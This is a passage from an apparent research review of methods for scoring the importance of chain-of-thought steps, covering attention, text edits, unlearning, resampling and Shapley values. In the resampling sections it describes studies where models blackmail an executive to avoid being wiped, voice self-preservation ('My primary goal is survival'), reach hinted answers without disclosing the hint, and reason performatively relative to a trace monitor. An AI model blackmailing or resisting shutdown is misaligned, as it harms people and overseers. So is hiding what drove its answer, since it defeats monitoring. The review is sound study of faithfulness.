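They chose heads by comparing the scores with labels. Three language models labelled the steps of traces for 300 fairly easy questions as essential or redundant, and the labels counted only where all three agreed. The best head in a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored the essential step above the redundant one in 95% of pairs, and the best in a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 96%. Most heads did no better than guessing. Agreement with labels from even very good readers of the text shows that the chosen heads are plausible, but not yet that they are faithful.

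Nie and colleagues ran an erasure test similar to Serrano and Smith's. They took correct traces for harder problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, removed either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, and had the model write a final solution. Removing the highest-scored steps reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, while removing the lowest-scored steps made little difference. This is evidence that the ranking contains information about importance. However, attention rankings also usually did well in the easier comparisons in 2019, and their weakness showed only when they were compared with a gradient ranking, which this test doesn't include.

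They also checked that the heads' accuracies stayed similar (correlations above 0.85) while the model trained to write shorter traces. This check is related to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with different random starting points, but it is much easier to pass because it follows a single model through further training.

The training method uses the scores to reward redundant steps less and to protect essential ones from penalties. On the smaller model, it produced traces 23% shorter than those from a comparable method with a length penalty but no step scores. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 61.8% and 62.2%.

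Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, average the attention over the answer's tokens as well, which doesn't change the ranking within a trace. They argue that a model has some implicit awareness of which steps it needs for its answer, and they cite earlier work in which attention helped to identify the tokens a model could discard. They use attention only to propose which steps to remove, and don't claim that it explains every dependency. A removal counts as successful only if the model then answers correctly in at least three of four attempts.

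This safeguard makes a bad ranking less harmful, but also makes the ranking's quality harder to judge. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced attention with random selection in one experiment. The table gives the averages over five benchmarks for models trained from Qwen3-8B.

| How the method chose steps to remove | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the middle layer | 79.00 | 5,874 |
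| Attention in the first layer | 78.72 | 5,899 |
| Attention in the last layer | 78.85 | 5,911 |
| Random | 77.90 | 6,511 |
| No removal inside the trace, only at the end | 78.68 | 6,628 |

Attention is clearly better than random selection here. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simple network, this test checks whether the weights help another learning process. It has the same limitation, since useful weights may reflect what is generally informative rather than what this model relied on.

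Liu and colleagues read the small differences between layers as a sign of robustness, but they may also mean that a large part of the benefit comes from surface features, such as numbers that occur in both the step and the answer. In the first layer, a token's vector contains information about the token itself and nothing yet from the rest of the text, so attention there can depend on little more than which words occur and how far apart they are. First-layer attention still achieved nearly all of the middle layer's reduction in length and most of its gain in accuracy over random selection. Ranking steps by the words they share with the answer would be a useful comparison.

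In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) present REDE, a method that uses attention to remove unhelpful steps before another program judges whether the answer is true. They annotated steps in traces for AIME 2024 and found that informative steps received an average attention of 0.0065 from the last token of the answer, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. Each step's score is the total over its tokens, so a step twice as long would score twice as high if attention were spread evenly. Differences in length may therefore explain some of the gap.

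Fang and colleagues warn that attention scores are less dependable for a single trace, because they vary with the trace's length and structure. They prefer to use the scores as training labels. From each training trace they take the steps with the most and the least attention, and they train a small network to separate the two groups in its own representation of the steps. They then use the trained network to choose which steps to drop from new traces, without using attention scores.

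On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they tested one detector of false answers with several ways of filtering the trace. They measured AUROC, the chance (in percent) that the detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. The detector scored 68.6 with the full trace, 63.2 after random filtering, 80.5 after filtering directly by attention and 87.3 after filtering with the trained network. Like ThoughtFold's comparison with random selection, this shows that attention is useful for another task. The gain from training on many traces also supports the warning about single traces, where a person debugging a model would want to use the scores.

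The results in these three papers come from removing steps or training on the scores, not from changing the attention weights themselves, as Jain and Wallace did. Testing this on a reasoning trace would take little compute. One could keep the text fixed, shuffle the selected heads' attention among the earlier sentences, and measure how much the predictions for later tokens change. For comparison, one could also set the weights in those heads equal, and make the same changes to randomly chosen heads. If shuffling the selected heads' attention hardly changed the predictions, then the predictions would not depend on which sentences those heads favour, and a high score from those heads would be poor evidence that a sentence mattered.

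## Editing a step into text the model would not have written

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to attention weights that no trained model would have produced. A similar objection applies to importance scores computed by altering the input. A classifier trained on whole photographs has probably never seen one with a black square in the middle, and a language model has seen few sentences with random words missing. When the output changes, part of the change may come from the lost information and part from the unfamiliar input. Editing a chain of thought raises the same problem, and the model can also react to the edit as it continues writing.

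### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input and rescored the remaining words, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. It still found the right answer when the question was cut to the word "did", although one would expect the surviving words to be the ones the prediction depends on. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

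On all three tasks tested, the text shrank to an average of about two words. People who saw the reduced questions scored 31.7 out of 100 on the reading-comprehension task, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full questions.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the models had not been trained to give low confidence on fragments. In another example, the paragraph said where two football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it, nobody could have known which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Leave-one-out correctly showed that the model was ignoring the team's name, so Feng and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the method. But the scores became erratic as more words were removed. In one question, removing a single other word moved "advertisement" from the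 most important word to the least important.

To fix this, they trained the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

### Training on inputs with gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when importance scores are computed from unfamiliar inputs, they don't reflect what the model learned from its data, as people expect them to. Suppose a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, and a word's importance is then measured by replacing it with a mask token. The mask never occurred in training, so the model's prediction for it depends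 largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does every importance score that uses that prediction. Earlier critics had objected that, with unfamiliar inputs, nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliarity changed the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this argument too weak, because for a single trained model it is clear that replacing the words changed the prediction.

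One study compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and a similar model, using accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered inputs were. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with the mask token worked best. Replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10 points worse. The fifth method, which averages the predictions over likely replacements from a language model, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best. This method is the closest to resampling a reasoning step, but accuracy is a doubtful measure of it because a likely replacement can change the correct answer. For example, "dull" might replace "brilliant" in a film review, and a classifier that then changes its prediction is working properly.

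The choice of method mattered much less after what Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words and 0.7 points less accurate on normal ones. When they searched at random for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence, the drop was smaller than before on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Part of the importance originally measured had therefore come from giving the models inputs they had never learned to handle.

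One could train a reasoning model on traces with missing steps in the same way, but the tradeoff seems worse than it is for a classifier. Rewarding the model for correct answers despite the gaps would probably teach it to depend less on any one step, and that dependence is what the experimenter wants to measure. The resulting model would also differ from the one people use.

### The first edits to chains of thought

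*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares reasoning in different languages, reports results for all four tests. The original experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces were short, averaging four sentences.

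The first test truncates the trace after a given sentence and makes the model answer, like the forced answers described earlier. In the second, another model rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continues from there. The third rewords the beginning of the trace and lets the model continue, to see whether the exact phrasing matters. The last replaces the whole trace with rows of dots, to see whether the model benefits merely from having more text to process.

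One question required calculating 24% of 30%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6% and, because 6% was not among the options, chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written text. How often the answer changed varied greatly between tasks. Averaged over the intervention points, truncating the reasoning changed the answer about 44% of the time on algebra problems and 2% of the time on easy science questions. Inserting a mistake changed it 52% and 7% of the time, respectively.

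Mistakes changed the answer more often than truncation did on all eight tasks. That isn't surprising, because a mistake replaces a correct statement with a wrong one. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the model sampled a new continuation after the mistake. A fairer comparison would also sample new continuations after the original sentence.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost the same. The dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, and they lowered it slightly on two tasks. Lanham and colleagues suggest that long rows of dots may be unlike anything in the training data. If so, the test shows that dots don't help the model, but it can't rule out useful hidden computation while the model writes ordinary sentences.

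### What an edit adds to the score

Suppose an experimenter replaces step $a_t$ with an edited sentence $e$, lets the model continue, and takes the difference in the chance of the answer of interest as the score. When this score is written in terms of advantages, the model's average continuation from $s_t$ cancels out:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_t,e) = A(s_t,a_t) - A(s_t,e).$$

The last term belongs entirely to the edit. It would be the same whatever step the model had originally written there.

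The plan in the first section's invented trace raised the share of rollouts reaching 400 from 40% to 90%, an advantage of 0.50. If someone replaces it with a plan that ignores the overlap, and only 10% of rollouts then reach 400, the original plan scores 0.80. But the inserted error might lead the model to correct the plan and account for the overlap, so that 60% of rollouts reach 400. The original plan would then score only 0.30, although it hasn't changed.

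One reason edits can understate a step's importance is that reasoning models often correct themselves. In a test like that of Lanham and colleagues, an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model was ignoring its reasoning. But if the model corrected the inserted mistake in writing, the answer stayed the same because of the reasoning. An image classifier can't correct itself this way because it produces its output in one pass.

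Edits can mislead in a second way when the experimenter wants to know what a particular thought would do, such as a moment of doubt about a harmful plan. An inserted sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings may have no effect because the model ignores it, even though the same thought in the model's own words might have changed the outcome. If the model ignores a quarter of the insertions and responds normally to the rest, a true effect of 0.40 is measured as 0.30.

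### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

Macar and colleagues tested this in two scenarios where a model can threaten to expose private information. In the blackmail scenario, an AI system called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The researchers used two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each.

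They then inserted sentences that might discourage the model by raising an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern or a question, or by pausing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's trace, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and used vector similarity to select those that expressed the intended meaning.

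Off-policy insertions usually changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. These results are from the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and just after each insertion. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept to its plan, or changed its plan. The table gives the percentages for ignoring the sentence and for changing the plan, on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

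| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

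In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11% of the resampled ones. However, the two kinds of insertion changed the plan almost equally often. Most of the gap in ignored sentences comes from cases where the model acknowledged a resampled sentence and then carried on as before. These local effects alone can't explain the much larger change in the blackmail rate, so the size or direction of the plan changes must have differed too.

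The mathematics results partly reverse the pattern. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. A handwritten "Wait, is this right?" fits almost anywhere in a calculation. Resampled sentences still had the largest average effect in mathematics on a 0-to-5 scale of how much the text changed, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the other types. The advantage of on-policy text is therefore well supported for these two decision-making scenarios and uncertain elsewhere.

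The comparison has other weaknesses. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responds to the idea just before it, while a typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The resampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more specific. The two kinds may also have been inserted at different positions in the trace, because there is no on-policy doubt to insert where the model never expresses any. In the mathematics experiment, the standard error for resampled sentences was three times that of the others, which suggests there were far fewer of them.

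Macar and colleagues tried to make inserted sentences probable under the model by having an AI agent write them while it could see the model's token probabilities. These insertions still had smaller effects than resampled sentences. A perplexity threshold, such as the one Nikankin and colleagues use to keep their selections of steps attainable, is therefore a useful filter, but it may let through text that the model would process differently from its own output.

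Text from a different context can still have a strong effect. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This text is also off-policy, because it was written for a different prompt, but the model did not immediately retract it. A coherent opening of many sentences is probably much easier to continue than a train of thought with one foreign sentence in the middle.

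### The price of resampling

Macar and colleagues name computation as the main limitation of resampling. With 100 rollouts from each of $N$ sentences of similar length, and with rollouts that cover on average half the trace, the model writes about

$$100 \times N \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50N$$

times as much text as the original trace contains. For 150 sentences that is 7,500 times as much. The total cost grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more sentences and each rollout is longer too.

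Most of this compute goes to measuring the outcome accurately, and continuing from a handwritten sentence takes just as many rollouts for the same precision. On-policy replacements add only the compute for writing extra candidates. If 2% of them express the intended meaning, finding one takes about 50 candidates, but each is a single sentence. Truncation and leave-one-out use much less compute because they generate no further reasoning, so they also miss any effect a step has on the later text.

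Researchers can save computation if they only need to know about types of sentence. To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a CV, sampled only one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one CV, noting that the candidate is bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence in one trace, so this design is little use for debugging a particular answer.

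### Unlearning a step

Deleting a step from a reasoning trace leaves intact what the model learned in training. The model can probably do without the sentence "Refract means to bend light", for example, because it already learned that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights instead of the text.

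For each sentence of a trace, the method trains a fresh copy of the original model for five rounds to give a lower probability to the sentence's content words. A second term in the training objective keeps the copy's predictions for sentences from other questions close to the original model's. Both models then answer the question directly, without reasoning. A step's score is the fall in the probability of the original answer, and the trace counts as faithful if at least one step changes the answer when unlearned.

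They tested this on four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning a step changed the answer in 22 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. The altered models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test and gave the same answers to at least 94.8% of a sample of other questions.

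The method only works on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. Tutek and colleagues assume that the internal reasoning is then the same in both cases. But the model may not have needed to write anything to answer these questions. The score measures whether the knowledge in a sentence supports the direct answer, not whether writing the sentence influenced it. The method is also hard to apply to mathematics, because a procedure is harder to unlearn than a fact.

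The bigger difficulty is damage to the rest of the model. Even if unlearning one step changes the answers to only 3% of unrelated questions, the effect adds up over a trace. A typical trace in this study had about five steps, and it counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If the changes were independent, unrelated damage alone would make a five-step trace count as faithful in $1 - 0.97^5$, or 14%, of cases.

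*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question. In the other, it unlearned the original step with its words in random order. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer.

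| Questions | Actual step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA (general) | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

On average, an irrelevant sentence changed the answer about 60% as often as the real step did. Longer traces had higher rates in all three conditions, as expected if each extra step is another chance for an accidental change. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the real step and the controls was much smaller. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach an answer, but have not tested this.

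These results also cast doubt on an argument by Tutek and colleagues. They found that the more thoroughly a model unlearned its steps, the more often its answers changed (a correlation of 0.89), and took this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But more thorough unlearning may simply do more damage. The controls don't show exactly how much, because the model may be able to work out a sentence's meaning from its shuffled words, and some sentences alter the weights more than others. Subtracting the control rate is therefore only a rough correction.

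### Interventional step credit

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, adapt unlearning to long mathematical traces. They keep the preceding reasoning in the prompt, because a step in a calculation usually depends on what came before it. Let $\hat y_t$ be the answer that the original model gives when it has to answer just before step $a_t$. They make the model unlearn $a_t$ and compute

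$$c_t = \big|\,\ell_{\theta}(\hat y_t \mid s_t) - \ell_{\theta_{-t}}(\hat y_t \mid s_t)\,\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{-t}$ for the weights after unlearning. The model writes no further reasoning, so it has no chance to compensate in the text.

Neither term includes the step itself. Li and colleagues assume that before the model writes a step, it has already formed some internal version of that step and of the reasoning to follow, and that its early answer draws on both. This may be true for short calculations, but if the model has to write out the work to reach the answer, $\hat y_t$ is little more than a guess. In the invented trace, for example, an answer forced before the plan is 400 only 10% of the time, so $c_t$ would probably measure a change of confidence in a wrong number. Like KL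 divergence, the score also has no sign.

In one check, they took a high-scoring and a low-scoring step from each of 100 traces, and found that unlearning the high-scoring steps changed the answer much more often. They sensibly subtracted the rate at which the original model's answers vary by chance. But they had selected the high-scoring steps because unlearning them had a large effect on the model's confidence in its answer, so this mostly checks that the score is stable. In another check, the altered models did about equally well on 25 unrelated problems whether they had unlearned high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. But 25 problems is a small sample, and they don't report what happens when the model unlearns an irrelevant or shuffled step after the same preceding text.

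Better evidence comes from using the scores in training. Li and colleagues scored the steps of 1,000 traces per model and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict which steps score highly. They used its predictions in reinforcement learning to protect important steps from a penalty on length. A 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 62% shorter on average over six mathematics benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. The attention-based method of Nie and colleagues reached 73.1% with somewhat longer responses. When Li and colleagues replaced unlearning with a simple perturbation of the step in a smaller experiment, accuracy was similar but responses were longer. This suggests that changing the weights gives a somewhat better signal for shortening traces. As with the attention scores, though, the scores' usefulness in training doesn't show that they are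 faithful.

When researchers change the weights instead of the text, the model no longer has to continue from a sentence it would not have written. But ordinary training did not produce the changed weights, so a change in the answer still reflects both the loss of a particular piece of information and a reaction to the intervention. Resampling avoids both unfamiliar text and unfamiliar weights, because it uses text the model wrote and leaves the model unchanged. Weights have no equally natural replacement, so researchers have to estimate the side effects with controls like those of Mitsuhashi and colleagues.

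It is also unclear how closely the two kinds of score agree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that earlier work had compared text-based and weight-based tests only descriptively. They study what happens when a model is trained to do better on one or the other. For importance scores, a more direct experiment would compute interventional step credit and resampling importance for the same steps, then repeat the unlearning with irrelevant steps of the same length. If the irrelevant steps produced a similar ranking of positions in the trace, the unlearning score would mainly reflect where the model's answer is easy to disturb.

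## Redundant steps and steps the model writes again

Even resampling changes only one step at a time, so the rest of the trace can compensate. If a trace contains a result twice, or the model can easily work it out again, changing one step may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on that result. The gradient has a closely related weakness.

### Saturation and the OR of two inputs

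Sundararajan and colleagues criticized gradients using the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose slope is zero at $x=2$ even though $x$ alone produced the output of 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes this effect, called saturation, as "the flattening of the model's output around the input". Sundararajan and colleagues say that in practice it makes gradients focus on irrelevant features. Guided backpropagation has the same problem because it passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active at the actual input.

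A bigger change than the gradient's tiny one doesn't always help. Let $x$ be the sum of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each of which is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). The network then computes "$a$ OR $b$":

$$f(a,b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b).$$

If both inputs are true, deleting either $a$ or $b$ lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the output is still 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, although deleting them together would change the output from 1 to 0.

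Shapley values give each input one half. They come from cooperative game theory, where $N$ players work together and $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds when the players join one at a time, taken over all possible orders $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(S_{i,\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{i,\pi})\Big],$$

where $S_{i,\pi}$ is the set of players who join before $i$. For attribution, the players are features or steps, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those in $S$ are present. In the OR example, whichever input joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, and each input comes first in half of the orders. With ten redundant inputs, each would get a tenth.

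Shapley values are the only way to divide the total payoff that satisfies three axioms. Players who always add the same amount get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But Shapley values don't handle redundancy well, because duplicating a feature changes the credit for all the others, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

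Suppose an answer needs both a plan and a number, and each gets a share of 1/2. If the number appears a second time in the trace, the plan's share rises to 2/3, because the plan completes the pair whenever it joins after at least one copy of the number. Each copy gets 1/6, so the number's total share falls to 1/3, even though the model may be using the same information as before. The analyst can avoid this change by counting the two copies as one step, but someone then has to decide which sentences are copies.

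Kumar and colleagues also point out that many Shapley methods test combinations of features that cannot occur together. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, these methods still change it separately. The steps in a reasoning trace often depend on each other in this way, so removing them in every combination produces some traces with conclusions but no working, and others with corrections of mistakes that are no longer there. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that even exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score.

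### Shapley values in a chain of thought

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2023 applied Shapley values to reasoning traces from models of that time. Its author first had GPT-4 solve primary-school word problems, then changed one random number in each correct trace by up to 3, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 did so 33% of the time. GPT-4 also succeeded 65% of the time on problems it could solve only with a chain of thought, so it can't simply have known the answers beforehand. One reader suggested that the model treats the wrong number as a typo and continues with the number it expected.

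The author then used Shapley values because a model may rely on several copies of a number at once, so that changing one copy has little effect. The author blanked out the numbers in a trace in different combinations and divided the credit for each number among the earlier ones. On one example trace, the credit was more spread out in more capable models. The average entropy was 0.80 nats for the oldest model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. If this pattern held in general, leave-one-out would understate the importance of steps more as models improved, but a single trace is very weak evidence.

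Another reader objected that Shapley values average over every possible order, while a language model writes its steps in one particular order. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If only the written order counts, the first statement of a result gets all the credit and the repetition gets none. Advantage and forced-answer importance do the same, because both compare the trace just before and just after each step. For two redundant statements, leave-one-out gives scores of 0 and 0, Shapley values ½ and ½, and advantage 1 and 0. Scoring the repetition at zero is reasonable for finding when the answer became available, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which copy the model read when it wrote the answer.

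### Keeping an idea out of the trace

Rollouts discard the text after the step, so a later copy can't hide the step's effect, but the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues count how many times the idea comes back before it stays away, and call this count the sentence's resilience. They resample from the position of the target sentence and find the most similar sentence in the new text. If the similarity is above the median, they resample again from that sentence's position, and repeat this until the idea stays away.

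Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares the answers after the original sentence with the answers in rollouts where nothing similar appears at that point or later:

$$C^{++}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t,\ a'_j \not\approx a_t \text{ for all } j \ge t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})\big).$$

This stricter rule made planning sentences stand out in the blackmail scenario, where the ordinary scores were nearly uniform. Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that such sentences are probably after-the-fact rationalisations and don't drive the blackmail.

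The score for self-preservation is surprisingly low even for a sentence with no effect, because with two outcomes and 100 rollouts, noise alone would produce a score of about 0.01. Perhaps nearly all rollouts ended the same way with or without the sentence, or the calculation pooled many sentences. In the first case, the outcome was already nearly settled, so hardly any sentence at those points could have scored highly.

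Removing a motive from the trace doesn't remove it from the prompt. The instructions in this scenario tell the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and the emails say that someone is about to wipe it. A sentence about survival may therefore add little to what the model has already read. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences at various points and found almost no effect on the blackmail rate. This suggests that writing the sentence makes little difference, but here too the prompt already contained the motive. They call the result a null finding and warn that the model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

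### The rollouts that remain

Counterfactual++ importance keeps only the rollouts in which no similar sentence appears, and these are not a random sample. In an invented example, 80 of 100 rollouts that start just before a planning sentence end in blackmail, and so do 80 of 100 that start just after it, so the sentence has an advantage of zero. Among the rollouts that start before the sentence, a similar plan appears in 76 of the 80 with blackmail and in 4 of the other 20. Removing the rollouts with a similar plan leaves 20, of which 4 end in blackmail. The score is the KL divergence between this 20% rate and the 80% rate after the original sentence, which is 0.83.

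That high score may mean that the model can't carry out blackmail without a plan. But the score would be the same if the model writes a plan whenever something else has already made blackmail likely, because filtering out the plans would also filter out those cases. The problem is worst for sentences close to the outcome, since rollouts will rarely end in a threatening email unless an earlier sentence drafts it.

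The resilience procedure suggests a better comparison. Instead of discarding the 80 rollouts in which the plan comes back, the analyst could cut each one just before the plan and resample until the plan no longer appears, leaving the earlier text unchanged. If half of these 80 rollouts still ended in blackmail, the total would be 44 out of 100 and the score would be 0.31. Macar and colleagues use their resilience analysis to find the rollouts for counterfactual++ importance, which may reduce the selection effect, but their formula conditions on the idea's absence without specifying how the analyst achieved it. Reporting the share of rollouts the filter removed would help readers judge how strong the selection was.

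This kind of selection would usually raise a score, so it casts more doubt on the high scores for planning than on the low scores for self-preservation.

### When every rollout succeeds

Advantage has no filter and so avoids this selection, but it has a built-in ceiling. The value of a partial trace is the average over all the steps the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities $\pi(a \mid s_t)$:

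$$V(s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a).$$

Since $Q$ is a probability, a step's advantage is at most $1 - V(s_t)$. If 95% of rollouts already reach the answer, no step can have an advantage above 0.05. If all of them do, every step the model might write there has an advantage of zero. This is why a logically necessary step can have zero advantage, as in Du and colleagues' example of the logical expression.

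The ceiling fits their finding that high-advantage steps are rare. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in the main test data from their smallest model with thinking mode off. Nearly all traces for the difficult AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while traces for the easier math problem sets were less likely to have one.

Turning thinking mode on raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before the response began, but that doesn't follow. A rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning after it, so a high value there shows only that the model will reliably find the answer, perhaps after several hundred necessary steps. Testing whether the model already has the answer would require making it answer immediately.

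Du and colleagues also tested how a hint affects the advantages. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 anecdotes in which most readers thought the narrator was in the wrong, and added a cue that the narrator was not. The model agreed with the cue's verdict 95% of the time when the cue was present and 37% of the time when it was absent. With the cue, the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the cued traces, even a step that mentioned the cue had almost no advantage, because the cue in the prompt had already determined the answer. A low score for such a step is therefore not evidence that the cue was unimportant.

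### Steps written after the answer is fixed

Forced answers can show whether the model already has its answer. Scalena and colleagues found that the answer's probability often jumps suddenly, and they call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The text after the boundary often expressed doubt or rechecked the work, but the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the trace epiphenomenal.

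They tested the boundary by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems, each by up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in what the model could still read, as well as in where the changes were made. When Scalena and colleagues changed the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier text, which was enough by itself to give the answer. When they changed the earlier text, they removed the rest, so the model had no second copy to use. A fairer test would change the earlier numbers and keep the later text. The results are consistent with the two halves being redundant, as in the OR example. The model does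 use the later text to some extent, since the answer changed in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong.

The boundary also depends on the reference point. In the invented trace from the first section, it would fall at the computation, whereas both rollout scores picked out the plan. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later steps useless, because they might, for example, adjust the model's confidence or help it answer a follow-up question.

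In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer: a probe on the model's activations and a monitor, which is a separate language model that reads the trace so far and reports whether it points to a final answer. They call reasoning performative if the probe or the forced answer reveals the final answer before the monitor does. They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on MMLU-Redux, which has mostly recall questions, and GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions.

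On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, which for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

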